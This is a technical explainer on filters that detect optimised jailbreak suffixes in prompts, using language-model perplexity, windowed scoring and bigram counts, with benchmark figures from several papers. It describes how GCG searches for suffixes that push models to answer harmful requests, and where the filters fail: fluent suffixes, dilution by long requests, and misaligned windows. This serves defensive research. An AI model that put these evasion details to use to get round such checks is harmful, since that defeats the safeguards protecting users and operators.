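# Detecting adversarial suffixes in language-model prompts with perplexity, bigram counts and entropy

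## Why an optimised suffix looks improbable to a language model

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to make a language model comply when it would otherwise refuse. The best-known suffixes are unreadable, consisting mostly of ordinary words, word fragments and punctuation marks in an order that people almost never write. A language model assigns probabilities to text, and it gives such an order a very low probability. A filter can therefore compute the probability of each incoming prompt and flag any prompt whose probability is too low.

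Two groups proposed filters of this kind in 2023, the year the attack appeared. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) scored prompts with GPT-2, a small open model. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) scored them with the chat models under attack. Later detectors replace the neural model with a table of word-pair counts, or track the model's uncertainty from one token to the next.

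### Tokens, refusals and the search for a suffix

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A tokeniser splits any string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, down to single letters if need be, so a text can never contain a token that the model lacks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Every token in a suffix is therefore in the vocabulary, and only the combination can be strange. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, given the tokens before it.

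Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous or prohibited material. A model typically responds to such a request with an apology and a statement that it cannot help, which Jain and colleagues call a refusal message. The training makes a refusal likely but does not make a harmful answer impossible. Alon and Kamfonas cite a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that any training that leaves some undesirable behaviour in place also leaves the model open to adversarial prompts.

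*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of methods for attacking generative models to find their faults, reports that certain suffixes make a model begin its response with an affirmative phrase and then continue with harmful content. The survey also reports that conventional keyword filters have difficulty detecting these suffixes.

The first suffixes that most detectors had to catch came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG repeatedly tries token substitutions in the suffix and keeps those that make a compliant answer more probable. It combines random search with the model's gradients, which indicate roughly how changing a token would affect the output. The version that Jain and colleagues tested produces a 20-token suffix, and they put the original attack's computing budget at 513,000 model evaluations across two models. Suffixes found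 on open models also work on some commercial models whose internals the attacker cannot see.

This search optimises only the probability of compliance. An English clause and a jumble score the same if they raise that probability equally, and there are far more jumbles. Jurafsky and Martin's figures for Shakespeare give an idea of how many more. His works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct, and those distinct words can form about 844 million ordered pairs. Even if no pair ever recurred, the works could contain only about one in a thousand of the possible pairs. A search that chooses tokens without regard to their neighbours will mostly produce pairs that don't appear there.

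Attacks on image classifiers usually require the altered picture to look normal to a person, but GCG has no similar constraint. Jain and colleagues argue that such a constraint has little value for language models because nobody checks the inputs by eye. An attacker can still add readability to the objective, which produces fluent suffixes that are much harder for a probability filter to catch.

### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

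Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Surprisal is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, a token with probability 1/100 has 4.61, and one with probability 1/100,000 has 11.51. Many papers call it negative log-likelihood, or NLL. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses the word perplexity even for single tokens, which makes it easy to confuse surprisal with the next quantity.

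Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over a stretch of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)$$

This equals the $T$-th root of the inverse of the whole stretch's probability. Dividing by $T$ is essential because the probability of any text shrinks as the text grows, so a filter without the division would flag every long prompt. Jain and colleagues omit the division when they first give the logarithm of perplexity, but include it, as is standard, when they define their filter. Some authors use logarithms to base 2, which give the same perplexity as long as the exponential also has base 2.

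Jurafsky and Martin interpret perplexity as a weighted count of the possible next words at each step. They imagine a language whose only words are red, green and blue. If a model gives each word a probability of 1/3, every text has perplexity 3. If it gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has perplexity 1.89, because the next word is usually easy to predict.

Both surprisal and perplexity need the token that actually occurred. Next-token entropy does not. It is the surprisal that the model's own probabilities lead one to expect, averaged over every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, define it as:

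$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible and low when one dominates. A program can compute entropy before it sees the token at position $t$, but it needs that token to compute surprisal. The second colour model shows the difference. Its probabilities don't depend on context, so its entropy is 0.64 nats at every step, whatever the text. The first row below is Jurafsky and Martin's example, and the other two extend it.

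| Text | Mean entropy | Mean surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| red red red red blue | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| red red red red red | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| green blue green blue blue | 0.64 | 2.30 | 10 |

In the first text, the colours occur in about the proportions that the model predicts, so mean surprisal matches the model's entropy. The two are equal on average when the text is sampled from the model. For text from any other source, mean surprisal can be higher or lower than the model's entropy. If the source produces token $v$ with probability $q(v)$, the expected surprisal is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_v q(v) \ln p(v)$. Cross-entropy is never lower than the entropy of the source, but it can be lower than the entropy of the model, as in the monotonous second text.

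A suffix from GCG resembles the third text. Its tokens come from a source very unlike the model, so their surprisal can be high even where the model's entropy was low. An odd token doesn't affect the entropy at its own position. It changes the entropy only at later positions, if it makes the following tokens harder or easier to predict. Surprisal-based and entropy-based detectors therefore respond to different effects of the same suffix.

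### Common tokens, common pairs, likely sequences

A string can be plausible at three levels: each token may be common by itself, each adjacent pair may be common, and the sequence as a whole may be likely. Consider this invented word salad:

> the of went my is have were go

All eight words are among the most common in English, but pairs such as "of went" and "is have" very rarely appear in sentences. If each word makes up 1/100 of ordinary text, a model that scores words separately, ignoring order, gives the string a probability of $(1/100)^8 = 10^{-16}$. Its perplexity is the eighth root of $10^{16}$, which is 100.

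Now suppose that each word has a probability of 1/100,000 given the word before it, with a start-of-text marker before the first. The probability of the string falls to $(1/100{,}000)^8 = 10^{-40}$ and the perplexity rises to 100,000. The words are the same, but mean surprisal rises from 4.61 to 11.51 nats because the second model takes their order into account.

Context makes ordinary text easier to predict. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that looked at single words, 170 for the bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, and 109 for the model that used the two preceding words. Much of a detector's power comes from the contrast with jumbled text, which context makes harder to predict.

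Common pairs do not guarantee sense, however:

> she was a lot of the door to

An eight-word string can be nonsense even if every adjacent pair in it (such as "she was", "a lot", "of the" and "the door") is common in English. If each word has probability 1/20 given the word before it, the bigram perplexity is 20, which is too low to look suspicious. A model that reads the entire context can detect the nonsense. If it assigns probability 1/10,000 to each of three words that are very unlikely in context, and 1/20 to each of the other five, the perplexity is about 206, roughly ten times the bigram figure.

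Claude Shannon's 1948 paper, which founded information theory, includes two strings of randomly chosen words, which *Plus* reprints in *good looking gibberish*. In one, he drew words by frequency alone. In the other, he made each word depend on the previous one, and the result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". This second string reads smoothly for a few words at a time but has no overall meaning.

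Suffixes from an unconstrained search tend to be improbable even when only pairs of adjacent tokens are considered. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that effective attacks rely on bigrams that are rare in real text or absent from it, so a table of bigram counts can serve as a detector. Neural models also assign these suffixes low probability. Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and found that nearly 90% had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. The rest scored above 200, except for a group that still contained the search's harmless starting string. These scores cover the whole prompt, including the readable request, which lowers the average. Scoring short stretches separately reduces this effect.

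### Improbable text and hostile text

A probability score contains no information about intent. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a small example with GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60, and "This film is bad", which means the opposite, has 237.38. Misspelling the first sentence as "This film is goodd" keeps the meaning but raises the perplexity to 1,044.97. That puts a harmless sentence in the same perplexity range as most of the GCG prompts that Alon and Kamfonas measured.

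A perplexity filter can also miss attacks written in readable text. Alon and Kamfonas scored 79 handwritten jailbreaks and found that their perplexities were low, similar to those of regular text. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar weakness with hostile instructions hidden in material such as retrieved emails. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search that produced uninterpretable tokens, but poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter detects improbable text, which is a by-product of only some searches, so a low score does not show that a prompt is safe.

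### How papers measure a detector

A detector scores each prompt and flags those that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary prompts it flags. The acceptance rate is the share of ordinary text it lets through, so it and the false-alarm rate add up to 100% on the same set of prompts.

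F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Alon and Kamfonas use F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight, because they would rather reject some harmless prompts than miss an attack. Both scores depend on the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacks and 10% of ordinary prompts. Its F1 is 0.90 on a test with 1,000 of each. On a test with 10 attacks and 1,000 ordinary prompts, the same detector flags 9 attacks and 100 ordinary prompts, and its F1 drops to 0.15.

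AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. It needs no threshold and does not depend on the mix of attacks and ordinary prompts. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score ranks the two no better than chance. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose ordinary prompts to have the same spread of perplexities as a set of fluent attacks. On that benchmark, the perplexity of the whole prompt had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 across six models. A detector with a high AUROC can still be poor, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many with a false-alarm rate that no service would accept.

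Papers on attacks more often report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer, as judged by a person, a rule or another model. Recall does not determine this rate. Alon and Kamfonas, for example, label prompts by intention and count an undetected attack as a miss even if the target model would have refused it.

Papers differ in which class they call "positive". Alon and Kamfonas call an attack a positive, and both they and Jain and colleagues use "false positive" for a harmless prompt that the filter flags. In the n-gram threat model paper, the positive class is natural text, so a true positive rate of 99.9% means that the filter accepts 99.9% of ordinary texts and stops about one in a thousand. This rate does not measure the share of attacks that the filter catches.

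## Scoring a prompt with a language model's perplexity

A perplexity filter uses a language model to compute the surprisal of each token in a prompt and flags the prompt if the average surprisal is too high. The average can cover the whole prompt or only a short stretch of it. The early filters used different models and stretches, and both choices affect which attacks a filter misses and how many ordinary prompts it flags.

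### From token probabilities to a decision

The model that scores a prompt can be different from the model that answers it. The filter only needs a model that exposes the probability of each token in the prompt. The model computes these probabilities in one pass over the prompt, without generating any text.

Suppose a five-token prompt has surprisals of 6, 2, 3, 1 and 3 nats. The mean is 3 nats, so the perplexity is $e^3$, or about 20. A filter can also skip the exponential and compare the mean surprisal with the logarithm of the perplexity threshold. Jain and colleagues define their filter this way. A mean-surprisal threshold of 6.91 nats is equivalent to a perplexity threshold of 1,000.

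The first token needs its own rule because no text comes before it. A program can put a start-of-text marker before the prompt or leave the first token out of the average. If it leaves the token out, a one-token prompt has nothing to average. This is probably why Alon and Kamfonas got undefined perplexities for messages such as "yes", "continue" and "389", which people had sent as ordinary replies in conversations with GPT-4. A filter needs a rule for such messages, and letting them through is reasonable because one token leaves no room for a suffix.

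### GPT-2 scores for attacks and ordinary prompts

Alon and Kamfonas generated their attacks by running GCG against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They produced 20 suffixes for each of 67 harmful requests, which took 50 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Some of the resulting prompts still ended in the string GCG starts from, a row of twenty exclamation marks. These prompts had GPT-2 perplexities below 18, since another exclamation mark is easy to predict after several. They did not work, so Alon and Kamfonas did not count them as attacks.

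For comparison, they scored 174,923 ordinary prompts from seven sources:

| Source | Kind of prompt | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir | Instructions with their inputs | 116,862 |
| Open-Platypus | Science, reasoning and question-answering tasks | 24,926 |
| SQuAD v2 | A passage and a question about it | 11,873 |
| Code search | Instructions about Python code | 10,000 |
| Puffin | Messages from people to GPT-4 | 6,994 |
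| BoolQ | A passage and a yes-or-no question | 3,270 |
| DocRED | Passages of several sentences | 998 |

Prompts in proper English generally had low perplexity. The high scores came from single words and short phrases, particularly those with non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks, so no threshold could catch every attack without flagging some harmless prompts.

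The mix is also probably easier for the filter than real traffic. Only the Puffin prompts, 4% of the total, are messages that people typed to a chatbot. The SQuAD and BoolQ prompts are edited passages that follow a fixed English instruction, so they are long and easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas list the lack of data on real interactions as one limitation of their work.

They then trained a LightGBM classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests to these two numbers, and adds up the trees' outputs. The table compares the classifier with two plain thresholds on the test set. The last column leaves out the handwritten jailbreaks.

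| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best single threshold was 997, practically the same as the 1,000 in the table. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set and none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

These scores also allow an estimate of the false alarms. In terms of counts, F2 is:

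$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{hits}}{5 \times \text{hits} + 4 \times \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

With 355 attacks detected and 27 missed, the classifier's two scores imply about one false alarm among the roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts in the test set. The same calculation for the threshold of 1,000 gives 30 to 80 false alarms and 20 to 30 missed GCG attacks. Using length therefore helped reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Even 80 false alarms is only 0.3% of the ordinary prompts, but false alarms at a rate that low can still far outnumber real detections when attacks are rare.

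The 99.1% comes from a narrow test. All the GCG attacks came from one search program, run with its default settings against one target model. Each of the 67 requests appeared with up to 20 suffixes, so a random split would put the same requests in both the training and the test data. The result shows that the classifier can recognise more attacks of the kind it trained on, but not how it would handle the same suffixes after much longer requests.

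### Dilution and the effect of length

Alon and Kamfonas explain that length helps detect GCG attacks because these are fairly long, each consisting of a full request and a suffix. Many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short. A reasonably long prompt with high perplexity is therefore suspicious.

Their plots also show that, among the GCG attacks, longer prompts have lower perplexity, and the points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Averaging alone can produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily mean that GCG finds less peculiar suffixes for longer requests.

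Let the request have a mean surprisal of $a$ nats and the suffix a higher mean of $b$ nats. If the suffix has $\ell$ tokens and the whole prompt has $T$, the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity is:

$$\ln \mathrm{PPL} = a + (b-a)\,\frac{\ell}{T}$$

As the request grows, $T$ rises, the suffix makes up a smaller share of the prompt and the perplexity falls towards $e^a$. The suffix stays exactly as strange as before. This dilution is easy to see with a 20-token suffix that averages 8 nats, placed after requests that average 3 nats:

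| Request tokens | Total tokens | Mean surprisal | Whole-prompt perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 6.33 | 563 |
| 40 | 60 | 4.67 | 106 |
| 100 | 120 | 3.83 | 46 |
| 400 | 420 | 3.24 | 25 |

Over a limited range of lengths, this curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The formula needs only the length and average surprisal of the request and of the suffix. It assumes that the suffix's surprisal doesn't depend on the request, which is a simplification, because a left-to-right model scores each token based on the tokens before it. Adding a suffix never changes the scores of the request's tokens, because the suffix comes after them.

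The pattern is therefore at least largely an artefact of averaging perplexity over a prompt. A classifier given both perplexity and length can partly correct for this, because it can learn that a perplexity of 300 is more suspicious at 60 tokens than at 6. But this correction fails for the 400-token request in the table, where the suffix raises perplexity only from 20 to 25. Ordinary prompts of that length differ in perplexity by much more than 5, so perplexity and length are not enough to identify the attack.

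Averaging also explains why short harmless prompts score so high. Suppose one token in a prompt, perhaps a typing error or a rare name, has a surprisal of 12 nats and all the others have 3. The prompt's perplexity is about 122 if it has 5 tokens, but only 24 if it has 50. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, one misspelt word raised the perplexity of the four-word film review above 1,000. A whole-prompt filter is therefore too sensitive to a single odd token in a short message and not sensitive enough to twenty in a long one.

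### Windowed perplexity

Windowed perplexity addresses the second problem by averaging over short stretches. With non-overlapping windows of $w$ tokens, the prompt's score is the perplexity of its worst window:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_w = \max_j \, \exp\left(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=jw+1}^{(j+1)w} s_t\right)$$

The program still runs the model only once. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes computing the log-likelihood of every token first, then averaging within fixed-size windows. Each token keeps the surprisal it had in its full context, so a window that starts mid-sentence doesn't get a higher perplexity merely because the filter split the sentence.

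In the example above, a 10-token window that lies wholly inside the suffix has a mean surprisal of 8 nats and a perplexity of about 2,981, whether the request before it has 40 tokens or 400. A window with five tokens from the request and five from the suffix has a mean of 5.5 nats and a perplexity of about 245. That is far above the request's 20 but below a threshold of 1,000, so the window would not be flagged.

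A suffix of at least $2w-1$ tokens always fills at least one whole window of $w$ tokens, wherever it starts. A standard 20-token GCG suffix is therefore long enough for 10-token windows, which require 19 tokens, but may not fill a 20-token window. Suppose the suffix follows a 50-token request. The third 20-token window then contains the last ten tokens of the request and the first ten of the suffix, and scores 245. The other ten suffix tokens form an incomplete window at the end. A program that discards incomplete windows gets a maximum score of 245, while one that averages over the ten tokens in the last window gets 2,981. The simplest remedy is to always score the last $w$ tokens of the prompt as an extra window.

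Overlapping windows avoid the alignment problem. If the filter moves the window forward one token at a time, any suffix of at least $w$ tokens fills at least one window, wherever it starts. This takes very little extra computation because the filter has already calculated the surprisals, but it gives each ordinary prompt more chances to exceed the threshold.

A windowed filter is more likely to flag a long harmless prompt than a short one, because each additional window is another chance to exceed the threshold. Suppose that one ordinary window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and that windows behave independently. A prompt with 5 windows then has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, while one with 50 windows has a 4.9% chance. The true figures would differ because odd tokens in real text tend to cluster, for example in a block of code. Windows prevent the rest of a long prompt from diluting an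 adversarial suffix's high perplexity, but they also make false alarms more likely as harmless prompts get longer.

A filter can reduce this computation by scoring only the parts of a prompt where an attack is likely. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter in its NeMo Guardrails library, describes a check that computes separate perplexities for the beginning and end of a prompt. It uses gpt2-large, a bigger version of GPT-2, and flags the prompt if either perplexity exceeds 1,845.65. The check runs only on prompts of more than 20 words.

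NVIDIA reports that the check catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04% of prompts that are not jailbreaks. The 49 follows from the threshold, which NVIDIA set at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts. The low false-alarm rate is more informative, but it comes from a particular English-language collection. Because the check covers only the two ends of a prompt, it can also miss a string in the middle, which a full set of windows would cover.

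The same library also has a rule to catch long, very predictable prompts. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. Many handwritten jailbreaks are long and predictable, but so are many ordinary prompts. Low perplexity is therefore much weaker evidence of an attack than very high perplexity. At the default threshold, the rule detects 31.19% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and flags 7.44% of the other prompts. Many of these false alarms resemble the standing instructions developers write for a chatbot.

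### Scoring with the model under attack

Jain and colleagues used self-perplexity, meaning each chat model scored the prompts it was about to answer. They tested five open models of roughly the same size: Vicuna, Falcon-Instruct, Guanaco, ChatGLM and MPT-Chat. For each model they built one filter that scored the whole prompt and another that scored it in 10-token windows.

They set the thresholds with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published along with GCG. The whole-prompt threshold was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, and the windowed threshold was the highest perplexity of any window in those requests, so neither filter flags an AdvBench request without a suffix. The filters only have to catch the suffix, because the model's own training should deal with plain harmful requests.

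Before filtering, the GCG suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% of requests to Guanaco, the two models used in the search. With the filters in place, the share of attack prompts that got through was 0% on all five models, except for 1% on ChatGLM with the whole-prompt filter.

Whole-prompt perplexity did so well here partly because AdvBench requests are short, typically one sentence, so a 20-token suffix makes up a large part of the prompt. If the requests had been several hundred tokens long, they would have diluted the suffix's effect on the score, and the whole-prompt filter would probably have missed many of the attacks.

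Jain and colleagues ran both filters on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions used to compare chat models. The table gives each filter's false-alarm rate, the share of these prompts it flagged.

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| Guanaco | 5.71% | 16.15% |
| ChatGLM | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.58% | 7.08% |
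| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

On average, 93.7% of the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. The rates varied a lot between models. The windowed filter flagged 16% of ordinary prompts with Guanaco as the scoring model but only 2.5% with ChatGLM. On ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, it flagged fewer prompts than the whole-prompt filter. The windowed filter is not automatically stricter, because each filter has its own threshold.

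Much of this is probably due to how Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds. AdvBench requests are plain English sentences, so their highest perplexity is a poor guide to the perplexity of lists, code or tables, which ordinary users also submit. The maximum also depends on a single request, so one badly worded entry could raise the threshold.

Jain and colleagues call perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed" and say that blocking one ordinary query in ten would be untenable. They see more use for it as a way to trigger other measures. A service could pass high-perplexity prompts to another defence, such as paraphrasing, or use the flags to help identify malicious users. A false alarm would then add some computation or make the answer slightly worse, but the user would still get a response.

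### Window length

A short window is less likely to mix the suffix with the request, but it averages over fewer tokens, so a single odd token has more influence. In the earlier example of a harmless token with a surprisal of 12 nats among tokens with 3, the perplexity is about 32 for a 20-token window containing that token, 49 for a 10-token window and 122 for a 5-token window. A window of only that token has a perplexity of more than 160,000, which is higher than the 2,981 of a window full of suffix tokens. A real suffix also contains some predictable tokens, and a longer window averages them with the less predictable ones.

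Jain and colleagues compared windows of 2 to 20 tokens and found that 10 tokens worked best on average. They tested suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, generated by a search that also optimized for low perplexity. The best window depended heavily on the length of the suffix, which a defender doesn't know in advance.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran a newer and broader comparison, with windowed perplexity as a baseline for their own detector. They tested five window lengths on six chat models, using 1,012 of their perplexity-matched ordinary prompts and 1,012 attacks for each model. Of each model's attacks, 200 came from GCG and the rest from four other methods, several of which produce fluent suffixes. The table gives the AUROC for each window length in tokens.

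| Scoring model | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Every window length beat whole-prompt perplexity, which stayed near 0.5. Windows of 20 tokens were the worst on all six models. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute this to windows that average suffix tokens with ordinary ones, as in the half-and-half case above. Between 1 and 15 tokens, most differences were small compared with the variation between test folds (standard deviations of up to 0.08). The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the single most surprising token detected suffixes better than any longer window.

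These results support 10 tokens as a reasonable default, but they don't show that it is optimal. They also show how much harder detection is outside the original GCG tests.

Researchers still use the 10-token design. *SCI-Defense* (2026) applies it to text written to manipulate the rankings that language models produce, where an attacker can hide a short optimised string in a long, natural description. Its filter uses the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) to score non-overlapping windows and takes the highest perplexity among them.

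### The choice of scoring model

An operator can score prompts with the model that answers them or with a separate model. Using the answering model can add almost no computation, because it has to process the prompt anyway. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that a proper implementation can get the perplexity from that same processing. This requires access to the model's token probabilities. A company that uses the model through another firm's API may receive only the finished text, in which case it needs its own scoring model.

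A small separate model such as GPT-2 can screen prompts for any chat model and block a prompt before the larger model starts processing it. However, its context window is shorter. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and the filter in SCI-Defense scores only the first 1,024. In a longer chat prompt, this could miss an adversarial suffix, because the suffix comes at the end. A filter therefore has to score a long prompt in several pieces, preferably overlapping so that the first tokens of each piece have context.

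A perplexity threshold applies only to the model it was set for. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* criticises neural perplexity because its values are not comparable across models. Different tokenisers alone can cause this. Suppose two models give the same text the same total probability, for a total surprisal of 24 nats. If one tokeniser splits the text into 6 tokens and the other into 8, the mean surprisals are 4 and 3 nats, and the perplexities are about 55 and 20. A threshold of 40 would then flag the text under the first model but not the second. An operator who replaces the scoring model, or switches to a new version with a different tokeniser, has to set the threshold again on fresh data.

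A larger model is not clearly a better detector. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's results, the best AUROC for Qwen2.5 was 0.91 with 7 billion parameters and 0.85 with 14 billion. For LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, the two sizes were within about 0.01 of each other. Alshaalan and Rodrigues selected a separate set of ordinary prompts for each model, so these comparisons are rough, but they don't show a benefit from using a larger model. A better language model assigns higher probability to ordinary text, which should reduce false alarms, but it may also do the same for some adversarial suffixes, making them harder to detect.

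The scoring model's training data probably matters more than its size. A model trained on little Turkish gives high surprisal to well-formed Turkish, so a filter built on it will flag normal Turkish prompts. NVIDIA intends both of its GPT-2 rules for English only and warns of significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 throughout and did not test whether another model would separate the groups better. Broader training would help with other languages and common programming languages, but some harmless text, such as a random identifier in a web address, is unpredictable to any model.

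## Scoring a prompt with bigram counts

A filter can calculate probabilities from a table of counts instead of using a neural model. The table records how often each token followed any given token in a large collection of real text, so a pair that rarely or never appeared there gets a low probability. Valentyn Boreiko and colleagues built such a filter for *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

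Boreiko and colleagues mainly wanted to compare published attacks, whose success rates are hard to compare because the attacks differ greatly in how fluent their text is and how much computation they need. They therefore set one rule for all of them: an attack counts only if its text is reasonably likely to occur in real writing. They call this rule a threat model, the security term for a statement of what an attacker can do. The same rule works as a filter on incoming prompts, and it takes very little computation because each pair of tokens needs only a table lookup.

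### From pair counts to a decision

The counts come from about 1 trillion tokens of Dolma, an open language-model training dataset of web pages, code, academic papers, books and Reddit posts. $C(a)$ is the number of times token $a$ occurs in this text, and $C(a,b)$ is the number of times $b$ comes directly after it. A simple estimate of the probability that $b$ follows $a$ is $C(a,b)/C(a)$. If a token occurs 1,000 times and a full stop follows it 200 times, the estimated probability of a full stop after that token is 0.2.

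This estimate fails for pairs that never occur. Their probability would be 0 and their surprisal infinite, so a single new pair would push any prompt over any threshold. Boreiko and colleagues avoid this with add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every possible pair:

$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b) + 1}{C(a) + |V|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It appears in the denominator because the formula adds 1 for each token that could follow $a$, and the probabilities still have to sum to 1.

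The filter then computes perplexity over a rolling window of 8 tokens. Eight tokens make seven pairs, so the score of the window that starts at position $j$ is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(j) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{t=j+1}^{j+7} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\right)$$

The filter flags a prompt if any window scores above 38,276, a threshold that accepts 99.9% of natural text. The eight-token windows overlap, so a 20-token suffix contains 13 complete windows wherever it starts. A window's score depends only on its own tokens, whereas in a neural filter the score also depends on the preceding text.

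The threshold of 38,276 is 10.55 nats (its natural logarithm), so the filter flags a window if its seven pairs average more than 10.55 nats, or 73.9 nats in total. Suppose an ordinary pair contributes 4 nats, and each unseen pair begins with a token that occurs a billion times in the corpus. An unseen pair then has a smoothed probability of about one in a billion, so it contributes about 20.7 nats.

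| Unseen pairs in the window | Total surprisal | Mean surprisal | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 4.00 | 55 | Passes |
| 1 | 44.7 | 6.39 | 595 | Passes |
| 2 | 61.4 | 8.78 | 6,490 | Passes |
| 3 | 78.2 | 11.17 | 70,800 | Flagged |

One odd token in an ordinary sentence, such as a typing error, can create two unseen pairs, one with the token before it and one with the token after. The filter in this example does not flag two unseen pairs. Two odd tokens side by side can create three, so the filter could flag a harmless prompt that contains an unusual first name and surname. A GCG suffix typically has many improbable pairs close together and should easily exceed the threshold.

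### How smoothing sets the cost of an unseen pair

For a pair that never occurs, $C(a,b)$ is 0 and the surprisal reduces to:

$$s = \ln\left(C(a) + |V|\right)$$

The second token has dropped out of the formula. The cost of an unseen pair depends only on how common its first token is. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of LLaMA-2's, the costs are:

| Occurrences of the first token | Cost of an unseen pair, in nats |
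|---|---|
| 0 | 10.37 |
| 10,000 | 10.65 |
| 1 million | 13.85 |
| 100 million | 18.42 |
| 1 billion | 20.72 |
| 10 billion | 23.03 |

This is a sensible way to treat unseen pairs. If a token occurs a billion times and another token never follows it, the pair is almost certainly unnatural. But when the first token occurs only a few times, most of its natural continuations will be missing too, because the corpus contains so few examples of it.

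When a token is very rare, the counts carry almost no information about what follows it. After a token that never occurs in the corpus, every continuation has a probability of 1/32,000 and scores 10.37 nats, whether it makes sense or not. That is just below the mean of 10.55 that triggers the filter, which is a reason not to reuse the threshold with another tokeniser. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each of these pairs would score 12.2 nats, and a run of seven would exceed the threshold. Few tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary are that rare in a trillion tokens of text, since the average token occurs about 31 million times, but larger vocabularies have more rare tokens.

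A pair can score high even if it occurs in the counted text. If its first token occurs a billion times, a pair that occurs once scores 20.0 nats, and one that occurs 100 times scores 16.1. The pair would have to occur about 26,000 times for its score to fall to 10.55 nats. The gradual scale helps because any collection of web text contains spam, broken files and other junk, so almost any pair may turn up a few times by accident. A filter that checked only whether a pair had ever occurred would treat these accidental pairs as normal language.

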